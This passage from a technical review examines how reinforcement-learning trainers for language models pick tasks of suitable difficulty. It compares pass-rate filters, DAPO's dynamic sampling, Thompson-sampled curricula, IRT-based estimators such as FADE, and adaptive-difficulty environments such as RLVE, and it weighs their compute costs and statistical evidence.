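In *DAPO*, adding dynamic sampling, which removes groups with identical rewards, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single technique in the paper. In Bae and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing such groups raised the average score by only 0.3 points. Part of the difference may come from how many groups had identical rewards, since the filter helps most when there are many. Part may be noise, since eight points on AIME 2024 correspond to only 2.4 problems. *DAPO* averages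 over 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from random answers but not the differences between training runs. It also added dynamic sampling after its other techniques, and the gain might have been different in another order.

Senghaas and colleagues discard the same groups but also record the results. Their system sorts tasks into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the policy has solved them, and the trainer controls how many tasks come from each pool. In the INTELLECT-3 run, each batch had 256 tasks with 16 rollouts per task. A task with a pass rate of 1 went into the easy pool, and the trainer never drew it again.

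This rule avoids spending rollouts on the same solved task twice, but it permanently removes a task after a single group in which every rollout succeeds, which can happen by luck. With 16 rollouts per group, a task with a true pass rate of 0.9 has a 64% chance of being removed within five draws. The risk was probably small in this run because tasks were rarely drawn that many times. The mathematics, programming, science and logic sets contain about 70,700 tasks, so one pass through them would take about 276 batches. In a small pool, the same rule would remove useful tasks much faster. It also would not detect if the policy later forgot how to solve a removed task.

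Microsoft AI uses groups of 128 rollouts and treats the first 16 in each group as a short test. The trainer continues only if the pass rate on those 16 is between 0.05 and 0.8, which means 1 to 12 successes. After all 128 rollouts, it keeps the group only if the pass rate is between 0.1 and 0.8. The table shows how the short test treats tasks with different true pass rates.

| True pass rate | Chance of continuing after 16 rollouts | Average rollouts generated |
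|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 79 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 127 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 61 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 0.7% | 17 |

The test stops nearly all saturated tasks after an eighth of the rollouts. It also rejects a quarter of tasks with a pass rate of 0.7, which would have been useful, but this does little harm if the trainer can draw them again later.

The final filter is much stricter than *DAPO*'s. In a group of 128, a task with a pass rate of 0.95 almost always produces some failures, so *DAPO*'s rule would keep it. Microsoft AI discards it because such a group gives little signal for its size.

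The pass-rate range from 0.1 to 0.8 also extends further below 0.5 than above it. Luo and colleagues set only an upper limit, and NVIDIA's target moves toward harder tasks. All three methods favor hard tasks, which makes sense when the policy is improving, because those tasks stay useful for longer.

Microsoft AI also uses pass rates to set a penalty on long answers. The penalty is 0.25 times the task's pass rate times the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. An answer of half the maximum length loses 0.1 points of reward on a task with a pass rate of 0.8, but only 0.0125 on a task with a pass rate of 0.1. The policy therefore learns to be brief on easy tasks but can still reason at length on hard ones.

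Some recent runs filter very little. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained NVIDIA's model separately on five sets of tasks written by experts for the data company Surge AI. The only difficulty filter they describe drops groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward. Their tasks may have been hard enough to need no other filter. On held-out tasks resembling the training data, the starting model passed 31% of the programming tasks and 40% of the tasks with complex instructions. Training raised these figures to 40% and 52%, still far from the ceiling. Three of the five sets also gave partial credit, which makes identical rewards less common.

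### The rules compared

A dash marks a missing figure or comparison.

| Source | Model that measures | Rollouts per task | Tasks or groups removed | Share kept | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Mistral Large 2, then a 24B model trained with reinforcement learning | 16 with each | Never solved, solved too often, or with a suspect answer key | 7.6% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72 | Above 0.7, later above 0.5; unsolved tasks beyond repair | – | Better than without harder tasks |
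| NVIDIA | The model before reinforcement learning, then its best later version | – | Solved every time | – | More stable than random sampling |
| *DAPO* | Current policy | 16 | All right or all wrong | Changes at each step | AIME 2024 score of 50, against 42 without the filter |
| Senghaas and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, then the current policy | 8 or 16, then 16 | Too easy for Qwen3-4B; later all right or all wrong | – | – |
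| Microsoft AI | Four solver models, then the current policy | 16, then up to 128 in training | Outside 0.05–0.8 after 16, outside 0.1–0.8 after 128 | – | – |
| Mehta and Chen | Current policy | – | Groups with identical rewards | – | – |

The evidence for specific thresholds is weaker than their precision suggests. None of the comparisons in the table tests one cutoff against another, so they can't show whether 0.7 is a better limit than 0.8. Bae and colleagues, however, compared several ranges and found little difference among the narrower ones.

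### What each kind of filter costs

Measuring pass rates across a large collection before training takes many rollouts. One pass over Mistral's 501,000 problems with 16 attempts each takes about 8 million rollouts, which would fill nearly a thousand of the largest batches Mistral used to train Magistral Medium. Luo and colleagues needed about 580,000 for their much smaller collection, and Senghaas and colleagues needed about 890,000. But these rollouts don't slow training, a small model can often produce them, and other runs can reuse the results.

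Discarding groups during training avoids stale measurements but takes more compute as the policy improves. Once 80% of groups are useless, as in Xu and colleagues' run, the trainer must generate five for every one it keeps.

*DAPO*'s argument that the extra rollouts can use idle time doesn't apply to systems with almost no idle time. Mistral, Microsoft AI, and Senghaas and colleagues all generate rollouts continuously while another part of the system updates the model. INTELLECT-3 used 44 of its 60 machines for generation and started a new group whenever one finished. In such a system, every useless group delays a useful one. The delay may be shorter than one would expect from the number of rollouts, because the hardest problems usually produce the longest answers.

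A short test like Microsoft AI's considerably reduces the number of wasted rollouts. Suppose again that 80% of tasks are useless, and that the first 16 rollouts identify all of them without rejecting any useful ones. For each useful task, the trainer generates a full group of 128 rollouts, plus 16 for each of four useless tasks. That is 192 rollouts instead of 640, or 1.5 times the useful number instead of five times. The reduction depends on large groups, since in a group of 16 the short test would be the whole group. With a model that predicts pass rates, like the one Gao and colleagues trained, trainers can skip even the short test.

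Whether measuring the whole pool again saves more rollouts than it uses depends mainly on the pool's size. *DAPO* has 17,000 tasks, so eight attempts at each would take 136,000 rollouts. If this reduced the share of useless groups from 80% to 50%, the trainer would need two groups for every useful one instead of five, saving about 24,600 rollouts per batch. The savings would exceed the rollouts spent on measurement after six batches. For NVIDIA's 350,000 tasks and batches of 2,048 rollouts, the same improvement would take about 460 batches to make up for the measurement. With a pool that large, it is probably better to measure only upcoming tasks, or to save the results of earlier training groups as Senghaas and colleagues do.

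Filtering can't make a pool of tasks last indefinitely. If 80% of *DAPO*'s 17,000 tasks were useless, filtering would leave 3,400, enough for fewer than seven batches before the trainer had to repeat them. Those tasks would saturate sooner because they would get all the training.

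## Can training choose tasks as an adaptive test chooses questions?

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the taker's earlier answers, so a strong taker soon gets hard questions and a weak taker gets easy ones. A training run could choose tasks the same way and avoid generating rollouts for those the policy always or never solves. But the policy's pass rates are hard to estimate because it keeps changing and rarely trains on the same task twice.

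### The adaptive-testing loop

Zhuang and colleagues describe the loop that most adaptive tests follow.

1. Before the test, the developers give the questions to other people and fit an IRT model to the answers. This produces a calibrated item bank, in which every question has a fixed difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameter.
2. The program starts with a provisional estimate of the taker's ability, such as the average.
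3. It asks the question with the most item information at that estimate. In the one-parameter model, this is the question whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
4. After each answer, it estimates ability again from all the answers so far and goes back to step 3.
5. It stops after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough, for example when the standard error falls below 0.3.

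Suppose the program assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and starts with a question of difficulty 0. If the taker gets it right, the most probable ability rises to 0.40, and the program asks a question of difficulty 0.40. If the taker gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to 0.07.

Early ability estimates are often far off, so a question that is ideal for the estimated ability may be a poor measure of the real ability. Some tests therefore choose questions by how informative they are over a range of abilities around the estimate. In one version that Zhuang and colleagues describe, the range extends 3/√t on either side of the estimate after t answers, or 3 units after one answer and 0.6 after 25.

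Developers also limit how often the program uses each question, a practice called exposure control. Otherwise almost everyone would get the most discriminating questions, and test takers could share them.

### What is different in training

| Adaptive test | Training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated item bank | Task pool with measured pass rates | Pass rates describe one model at one time |
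| Provisional ability | Estimated skill or pass rates of the policy | The estimate ages with every update |
| Most informative next question | Tasks likely to produce mixed groups | The trainer chooses a whole batch at once |
| New estimate after each answer | New estimate after each batch | The same rollouts also change the policy |
| Stopping rule | Held-out scores level off, or few useful tasks remain | A precise estimate is not the goal |
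| Exposure control | Limit on repeats | The risk is memorization, not leaks |

An adaptive test treats ability as constant, so it can weight the first and last answers equally. But a model improves during training, so a result from 200 steps ago comes from a weaker policy than the current one.

New results for a particular task also arrive very slowly. Koyluoglu (2026) calculates in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that with batches of 4 to 32 tasks and a pool of about 38,000, the average task comes up between 0.03 and 0.21 times in 250 training steps. Larger batches help, but pools are often larger too. With 150,000 tasks and batches of 256, a task comes up about once every 586 steps.

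Test designers can estimate a question's difficulty from many other people's answers, but a training run has only one test taker, the model being trained. Its designers therefore have to estimate a task's difficulty from earlier attempts at it, similar tasks, other models' results or the task's text.

### A record for each task

The simplest approach is to record the policy's results on each task. GRESO counts how many groups of rollouts in a row, up to the task's most recent, had zero reward variance. The longer the streak, the more likely GRESO is to skip the task before generating rollouts, but it always leaves some chance of trying the task again.

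MoPPS keeps a Beta distribution over each task's pass rate, with two parameters that act as counts of successes and failures. If both start at 1, every pass rate is equally likely at first. Six successes and two failures raise the counts to 7 and 3, which gives the distribution a mean of 0.7. MoPPS draws a random pass rate from each task's distribution and selects the tasks whose draws are closest to a target near one half. The draws for a task with few results vary widely, so it still gets selected now and then.

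Old results can dominate such a record. Suppose the policy fails a task eight times early on, so the task's counts are 1 and 9. The policy then improves until it solves the task half the time, and the next group has four successes and four failures. The counts become 5 and 13, with a mean of 0.28, well below the true 0.5. Older results can be discounted, but the estimate then rests on even less data.

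*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) compares both methods with random selection in the same trainer, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 250 MATH tasks and batches of eight tasks with eight rollouts each. In the first ten steps, 38% of groups had zero variance with random selection, 41% with GRESO and 43% with MoPPS. This is unsurprising, since ten steps cover at most 80 of the 250 tasks, and the rest have no history yet. By step 30, MoPPS had wasted 621 of 1,920 rollouts, against 701 for GRESO and 749 for random selection. Records therefore start to help, but slowly, and large training runs use far more than 250 tasks.

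### Pooling tasks into bins

Koyluoglu's method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum, groups similar tasks into bins and keeps one record for each bin. Before training, the model attempts every task eight times, and the trainer sorts the tasks into nine bins by number of successes, from zero to eight. A 250-step run with eight tasks per step makes 2,000 task draws, or about 222 per bin on average, which is plenty for estimating an average.

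For each bin, the trainer estimates the *reward spread*, the standard deviation of rewards within a group. With k successes in eight rollouts, the spread is √(k(8 − k))/8. It is 0.5 for four successes, 0.33 for one or seven, and 0 for none or eight. The trainer represents the estimate as a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and every bin starts with m = 0.3 and v = 0.01.

1. For each place in the batch, the trainer draws a random number from every bin's distribution. It then picks a random task from the bin with the highest number. This is Thompson sampling, an established method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs.
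2. The policy generates the rollouts, and GRPO trains on all of them.
3. The trainer compares the spread z of each group with the estimate for its bin. It first increases the variance slightly, to v′ = v + 0.00001, and then computes

   g = v′ / (v′ + 0.0356)

   new m = m + g(z − m)

   new v = (1 − g)v′

4. In bins that had no tasks in the batch, v grows by 0.00001, up to its starting value of 0.01.

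The constant 0.0356 is the measured variance in spread between groups in the same bin. At the start, g is about 0.22, so a first group with four successes would raise m from 0.30 to 0.34, and a perfect first group would lower it from 0.30 to 0.23. As results accumulate, v and g shrink, and a single lucky group changes m less.

The curriculum behaved somewhat like an adaptive test. Over 500 steps, it took 89% of its tasks from the bins with three, four or five successes, which hold 18% of the pool. It also moved to harder tasks as the policy improved, without a schedule. The share from the five-success bin fell from 19% in the first 100 steps to 8% in the last 100, while the share from the three-success bin rose from 22% to 35%.

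### What the curriculum gained

Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 mathematics tasks from DeepScaleR. Some runs used the curriculum and others used uniform random sampling. The 168 runs covered ten ways of dividing a batch into tasks and rollouts, with two runs per setting and a learning rate tuned separately for each method. The untrained model solved 37.5% of held-out problems. The best setting with uniform sampling reached 41.6%, and the best with the curriculum reached 42.9%, which is about a 32% larger gain over the untrained model.

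That comparison is fairly uncertain. Single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the difference between two averages of two runs each also has a standard error of about 0.8. The 1.3-point lead is only 1.6 times that, and each figure is the best of many. The average over all ten batch designs is better evidence. There, the curriculum led by 0.64 points, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero, and it was ahead in seven of the ten designs.

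Uniform sampling and the curriculum also worked best with different batch designs. Uniform sampling did best with four tasks and 16 rollouts each, because large rollout groups are its only protection against zero reward variance. The curriculum did best with 32 tasks and four rollouts each, which fits Gao and colleagues' case for small rollout groups on well-chosen tasks.

Koyluoglu compared more methods with batches of eight tasks and eight rollouts each.

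| Method | Held-out accuracy | Rollouts during training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.2% | 16,000 |
| One-off filter, keeping tasks with 1–7 successes | 41.2% | 16,000 |
| One-off weighting toward harder tasks | 41.6% | 16,000 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3% | 16,000 |
| *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 34,280 |

Dynamic sampling matched the curriculum's accuracy but generated 2.1 times as many rollouts. The two one-off methods never updated their selection during training, yet they recovered half to two thirds of the curriculum's gain over uniform sampling.

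The rollout counts leave out the 303,760 rollouts used to sort the tasks into bins, 19 times as many as the training run itself used. The curriculum uses 18,280 fewer rollouts per run than dynamic sampling, which needs no bins, so it would take 17 runs on the same pool to make up for the sorting. The bins probably don't need to be so precise, though. When Koyluoglu measured 500 tasks again with 16 rollouts each, 34% of them moved to a different bin, but the bins' average spreads hardly changed.

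The advantage over one-off selection may also be small because the policy changed little. In the four-success bin, the pass rate rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 over 500 steps. In the one-parameter model, this is a gain of 0.28 units of ability, compared with roughly 2 units for Magistral Medium. Updating the selection should matter more in a run like Mistral's, but no experiment here tests that.

### Borrowing answers from other models

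ThinkPrior gives each task a starting estimate from another model's answers, much as a test developer calibrates questions on other people. Sha and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct attempt each of the 250 tasks 16 times, then converted its success rate into Beta counts worth about four rollouts in total. If the small model solved a task 75% of the time, the counts start near 3 and 1. They then add the policy's own results to these counts. They keep the starting counts small because those counts describe a different model.

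At each step, ThinkPrior selects the tasks with the highest chance of a mixed group, averaged over the Beta distribution. In the first ten steps, 14% of its groups had zero variance, compared with 38% under random selection. To isolate the effect of the starting estimates, Sha and colleagues ran the same method 16 times with them and 16 times with identical counts for every task. The starting estimates cut early zero-variance groups by 55%. They made no clear difference to final accuracy on MATH500, where the gain was 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5.

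Combined with dynamic sampling, ThinkPrior reduced the rollouts in a 60-step run from 8,256 to 7,381 at the same accuracy. That saves 875 rollouts, fewer than the 4,000 the small model generates in preparation. If a rollout from a 3-billion-parameter model takes three sevenths as much compute as one from a 7-billion-parameter model, two runs on the same tasks save enough compute to make up for the preparation.

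Sha and colleagues also took starting estimates from a two-parameter IRT model fitted to the answers of several models. These estimates ranked the whole pool better than the small model's success rates did: their correlation with measured pass rates was 0.76, compared with 0.62. But among tasks with more than an 80% chance of a mixed group, the correlations were only 0.45 and 0.38. Much of the IRT model's advantage therefore came from ordering tasks that were far too easy or too hard, which a trainer would skip anyway. The two sets of estimates also led to similar shares of early zero-variance groups, at 12.5% and 13.8%.

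ThinkPrior's advantage fades as training continues. With a pool of 1,200 tasks, 12% of its groups had zero variance in the first ten steps, but 40% did over the whole 200-step run. One likely reason is that ThinkPrior never discounts old results, so a task's early failures still count after the policy has mastered it.

### Predicting from the text

A trainer can also predict pass rates from the tasks' text, as Gao and colleagues do. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to make these predictions. For the first 100 steps, BERT only learns from the policy's results. After that, the trainer keeps tasks with predicted pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, and BERT continues to learn from their rollouts.

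With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.9 to 39.4, with almost the same computing time as plain GRPO. *DAPO* reached 39.8 but took 1.7 times as long. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.3 points on *DAPO*'s tasks, 0.8 on an easier collection and 1.5 on a harder one. Zhao and colleagues explain that the filter has little to remove when most tasks already suit the model.

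Text can also show which tasks resemble each other. In *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a text-embedding model to connect each task to its nearest neighbors in meaning and difficulty. Tasks in the same cluster share an estimated pass rate, and neighbors tend to belong to the same cluster. New rollouts can move a task from one cluster to another, whereas Koyluoglu's tasks stay in their original bins. The drawback of both approaches is that tasks with the same estimate may have quite different true pass rates.

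### Separating ability from difficulty

IRT can share results between tasks and still give each task its own difficulty. Researchers first used it for curricula in supervised training. In *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, Lalor and Yu (2020) estimated a language model's ability at every pass through the data and trained it on examples no harder than that ability. This rule would work poorly for GRPO because it keeps examples well below the model's ability. A model can still learn from these in supervised training, but it learns nothing from a group of perfect rollouts.

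Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, apply IRT to reinforcement learning. They start from the observation that a policy's ability changes quickly during training, while the order of difficulty among similar tasks changes slowly. A single record per task has to follow both. If it forgets quickly, it loses the order, and if it forgets slowly, its pass rates are out of date. FADE therefore estimates them separately:

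log-odds of success on task i = zᵢ·θ − bᵢ

Here θ is a list of 32 numbers for the policy's current skills, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and zᵢ is a list of how much the task depends on each skill. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With one skill and zᵢ = 1, this is the one-parameter model. The values of zᵢ act as discriminations, but FADE takes them from an embedding of the task's text and never changes them.

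FADE updates its estimates after every batch.

1. It multiplies the old θ by 0.82 and increases its uncertainty, because the policy has changed since the last batch.
2. It converts the s successes in n rollouts of each task into an approximate observation of the log-odds, yᵢ = (s − n/2)/ωᵢ. The weight ωᵢ is n/4 if FADE expected a pass rate of 0.5, and smaller for more extreme expectations. Six successes in eight rollouts then give y = 2/2 = 1, close to the actual log-odds of ln 3 = 1.10.
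3. It adjusts the skills to fit the whole batch:

   new θ = θ + Σ × (sum over tasks of wᵢzᵢ(yᵢ + bᵢ − zᵢ·θ))

   The term in the inner brackets is the difference between the observed and the predicted log-odds. Σ is the remaining uncertainty about the skills, and wᵢ is ωᵢ reduced to allow for uncertainty about bᵢ.
4. It adjusts the difficulty of each task in the batch to fit what is left over:

   new bᵢ = bᵢ + τᵢ²ωᵢ(zᵢ·θ − bᵢ − yᵢ)

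   where τᵢ² is the uncertainty about that difficulty.

If many geometry tasks go better than expected, FADE mostly raises its estimate of the policy's geometry skills, which immediately raises the predicted pass rates of all other geometry tasks. If only one task does, FADE mostly lowers its estimate of that task's difficulty.

As Duncun and colleagues describe the method, θ cannot represent an equal improvement on every task, which is what a rise in ability means in ordinary IRT. They subtract the average from the text embeddings before extracting the 32 skills, so each entry of zᵢ averages zero over the pool, and so does zᵢ·θ for any value of θ. The slow-moving difficulties have to absorb the equal improvement, although the method separates them from θ to avoid this. Adding one skill with the same value for every task would fix the problem.

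### How well FADE predicts and trains

Duncun and colleagues compared several estimators on a recorded training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table shows how closely each estimator's ranking of tasks by pass rate correlated with measurements from eight fresh rollouts. DPS also keeps a Bayesian record for each task, and the text predictor comes from Gao and colleagues' method.

| Estimator | First pass through the data | Third pass | Computing time |
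|---|---|---|---|
| Eight extra rollouts | 0.93 | 0.96 | 42.8 hours |
| Text predictor | 0.41 | 0.58 | 6.9 hours |
| Record per task (DPS) | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.05 hours |
| FADE | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.06 hours |

The record per task becomes quite good once most tasks have a history, but FADE is useful much earlier. When Duncun and colleagues removed the skills and kept only the difficulties, the correlation over the whole run fell from 0.82 to 0.65. Replacing the text-based zᵢ with random values gave 0.66, so the text seems to show which tasks draw on the same skills.

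They then added FADE to four existing methods for selecting tasks or distributing rollouts. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 2.9 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 1.3 to 1.8 with Llama-3.2-1B. With Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, it rose by 2.1 to 2.8 points, so the gains did not shrink as model size increased in this range. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 24.2% to 27.8%.

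These results call for some caution. The stated budget is 1.44 million rollouts, but the reported settings of 450 steps, 256 tasks per step and an average of eight rollouts per task give about 920,000. The largest gain, 2.9 points, came from replacing the predictor in Gao and colleagues' method. The original method scored two points below plain GRPO in these experiments, although Gao and colleagues had found it better, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline.

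### Should uncertainty raise a task's score?

FADE scores each task by its chance of producing a mixed group, and adds a bonus if the task's pass rate is uncertain. Duncun and colleagues say the bonus comes from a second-order expansion, but that expansion gives a penalty instead.

The chance of a mixed group with G rollouts is

Φ(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the pass rate is uncertain, with mean p and variance V, the expected chance is approximately Φ(p) + ½Φ″(p)V. The second derivative is

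Φ″(p) = −G(G − 1)(p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2))

which is negative for every pass rate between 0 and 1. With eight rollouts and p = 0.5, it is −1.75. If the log-odds have variance s², then V is about (p(1 − p))²s², or s²/16 here. The expected chance of a mixed group is therefore about 0.055s² lower than it would be for a task known to have a pass rate of 0.5. FADE's formula raises the score by 0.219s² instead.

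The appendix of *FADE* gives the second derivative with its minus sign, then replaces the derivative with its absolute value and calls the result an optimistic exploration bonus. It also multiplies by p(1 − p) where the expansion has [p(1 − p)]², which makes the bonus even larger. An exploration bonus is a legitimate choice, but it doesn't follow from the expansion, and the score is no longer a probability.

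The bonus also changes which tasks rank highest. FADE assigns every unseen task a variance of at least 1, and the table uses exactly 1.

| Predicted pass rate | Chance of a mixed group if the prediction is exact | Expected chance with variance 1 | FADE's score with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Among unseen tasks, FADE ranks those with a predicted pass rate of 0.85, or even 0.95, above those at 0.5. The formula favors fairly easy tasks and, by symmetry, fairly hard ones, although Duncun and colleagues say that the bonus favors uncertain tasks near the limit of the policy's ability. In a pool near its ceiling, where most unseen tasks are easy, favoring easy tasks could waste many rollouts.

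Sha and colleagues prove the opposite rule for ThinkPrior. If two tasks have the same average pass rate, the one whose rate is known more precisely has the higher expected chance of producing a mixed group. An estimate of 0.5 may mean that the policy solves the task half the time, or that the trainer doesn't know whether the policy always or never solves it.

That rule is right if only the next batch matters. Over a longer run, trying uncertain tasks can reveal good ones the trainer would otherwise miss. Removing FADE's bonus lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points in both settings that Duncun and colleagues tested, so some exploration probably helps. Thompson sampling explores more cautiously, because an uncertain option gets low draws as often as high ones.

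### Going back to tasks that gave no signal

An adaptive test has no reason to repeat a question in case the taker has improved. In training, however, a task that the policy never solved at step 50 may be ideal at step 500. Koyluoglu cites a search-agent run in which about 20% of tasks went from zero-variance to mixed groups.

Starting estimates can also be wrong. In Sha and colleagues' pool, 76 tasks had a good chance of producing mixed groups, but the small model solved 21 of them either every time or never, so ThinkPrior ranked those 21 near the bottom. The policy had nevertheless tried at least 14 of them by step 30, because higher-ranked tasks fell in the ranking as it mastered them. The selector soon reaches low-ranked tasks in a pool of 250, but it might never reach them in a pool of 100,000.

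The Thompson-sampled curriculum is supposed to return to neglected bins as the uncertainty in their estimates grows, but it grows very slowly. If a bin produces six zero-variance groups and then gets no more tasks, its estimated spread is 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.06, while the most useful bins have a spread of about 0.40. After another 250 steps, a full run in most of Koyluoglu's experiments, the standard deviation has grown only to 0.08, so the bin would still need a draw more than three standard deviations above its mean to compete. The bins of tasks that the untrained model always or never solved held 51% of the pool and received 0.3% of the draws.

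Even when such a bin comes up, the trainer gets a random task from it. The never-solved bin has about 13,000 tasks, so a single group shows very little about which of them the policy can now sometimes solve. Retesting them all would take about 500 batches if the trainer reserved 5% of each 512-task batch for it. FADE's approach is more promising because progress on some tasks raises the predicted pass rates of related ones before the policy tries them again.

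### When adaptation fails to help

Adaptive selection can remove most zero-variance groups without improving the model. Across Koyluoglu's ten batch designs, the share of these groups that the curriculum removed did not correlate with its gain in accuracy. With four tasks and four rollouts per task, the curriculum removed 55% of them but scored 1.4 points below uniform sampling. It fell behind in three designs, all with batches of only four tasks, which often came from just one or two bins.

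The gain grew with the variety of bins in a batch (correlation of 0.88). But when Koyluoglu increased the variety without changing the batch size, accuracy improved much less than expected from this correlation, so variety may not be the main cause of the gain.

Large batches can also make selection unnecessary. With Qwen3-4B and eight tasks per step, the curriculum scored 57.6% after 500 steps and uniform sampling scored 55.7%. With 64 tasks per step, both scored 57.6%. The curriculum therefore saved computation, since it reached the same score with the smaller batch, using an eighth of the rollouts. However, these were single runs.

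Adaptive selection may also fail to get a usable signal from the policy. Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The four difficulty levels have two, three, four and five numbers. A fixed curriculum moves from the first level to the last over 1,600 steps. The adaptive version tests the policy on 100 puzzles per level every 100 steps. It speeds up if accuracy is above an upper threshold, slows down if accuracy is below a lower one, and mixes in more levels if the policy gets worse at easy puzzles.

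| Random seed | Plain GRPO | Fixed curriculum | Adaptive curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Average | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

The adaptive curriculum beat the fixed one with all four seeds, but more than half of the total difference came from seed 43. Pant and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, and a paired t-test on the four differences gives a p-value of about 0.11. They also used seed 42 to tune the thresholds.

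With seed 44, the policy stayed weak on three-number puzzles, but the speed control received no signal after step 200 and returned to the preset pace. Accuracy was evidently too low to trigger a speed-up but not low enough to trigger a slowdown. The lower threshold for these puzzles was 10%, so a policy that solved 15% of them would still move on to harder ones on schedule. The control did mix in more easy puzzles, which may have helped.

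Even with a clear signal, the control could not have changed the difficulty much. Halfway through training, the preset pace centers on puzzles with about 4.1 numbers, compared with 3.8 at the slowest pace allowed and 4.4 at the fastest. Wider limits would let the curriculum advance more slowly when the policy does poorly, but Pant and colleagues warn that overly strict thresholds can stop a curriculum from advancing at all. A policy that only gets easy tasks may never reach the accuracy required to move on to harder ones.

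## Can the difficulty of a task be adjusted to follow the model?

Choosing tasks well only helps while the pool still has tasks that the policy solves only some of the time. Once those run out, the trainer has to change the old tasks or make new ones. A program can generate longer versions of the same problem, hints can make a hard problem easier, and a second language model can add requirements or invent problems. These methods give the trainer control over difficulty, but a task can also become harder in ways that teach the policy nothing useful.

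### Generating tasks at a chosen level

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 programs, called environments, that each generate unlimited problems of one kind and check the answers. Every environment has a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Checking is often much easier than solving. In the integration environment, for example, the program generates a function, differentiates it and gives the policy the derivative to integrate. It checks the answer by differentiating it, so it never has to integrate.

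The trainer keeps a separate range of levels for each environment and adjusts it as follows.

1. The range starts with level 0 only.
2. For each new task, the trainer picks a level at random from the range, and the environment generates a problem at that level.
3. The trainer counts the correct and total rollouts at the top level of the range.
4. When the total reaches eight times the group size, or 128 rollouts with groups of 16, the trainer checks the accuracy. If it is at least 90%, the top level rises by one. The counts then restart from zero, whether or not the level rose.
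5. If the range now has more than four levels, the trainer drops the lowest.

In the sorting environment, the policy must sort a list of numbers in ascending order without running code. The list has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers at level d, so each level makes it about 10% longer.

| Top level | Levels in use | Approximate length of the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 7–10 | 6 to 8 |
| 20 | 17–20 | 15 to 20 |
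| 30 | 27–30 | 39 to 52 |

When the policy sorts 90% of the 20-number lists correctly, lists of about 22 numbers enter the range and lists of about 15 leave it.

The 90% threshold keeps the tasks fairly easy. Suppose each level lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5, and the policy has just reached 90% at the old top level. The four levels now in use have pass rates of about 85%, 90%, 94% and 96%. About 72% of groups of 16 rollouts are mixed, which is a healthy share, but the tasks have less than a third of the item information of tasks with a pass rate of one half. The tasks are also hardest for the policy at this point, because further training raises the pass rates until the next level opens. A lower threshold would bring the pass rates closer to one half.

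### What adaptive difficulty gained

Zeng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on a single environment, either sorting or multiplication, and compared the adaptive range with three fixed ones. With levels 0 to 1, the effective prompt ratio eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, because the policy had mastered every problem the environment could produce. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, the ratio stayed above zero but well below that of the adaptive range, because many problems were too hard. The adaptive range did about as well as, or better than, the fixed range of 0 to 20, even though the test problems came from levels 0 to 19, which nearly matched that fixed range.

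The widest fixed range is a weak baseline in the sorting experiment because about a sixth of the levels had problems whose answers were too long for the policy to write. By the formula, level 84 has about 9,000 numbers, and the policy could write at most 8,192 tokens.

A trainer with one environment could find a good fixed range by trial and error, but this is impractical with hundreds. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments at once, and after 400 steps the top difficulty levels ranged from 0 to 12. Adaptive training beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 for all four models on problems from 50 other environments. But the test favored the adaptive runs, because its problems came from levels 0 to 4. The adaptive runs started at level 0 and moved up only after success, while about three quarters of the tasks in the fixed runs were above level 4.

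Starting every environment at level 0 is also slow. If each step draws 384 problems, an environment gets 1.5 on average, and about a quarter of those are at its top level. One check needs eight top-level problems, which take about 21 steps to collect, so even a policy that solved everything could climb only about 20 levels in 400 steps. For a strong policy, it would probably be better to try a few levels first and start near the right one.

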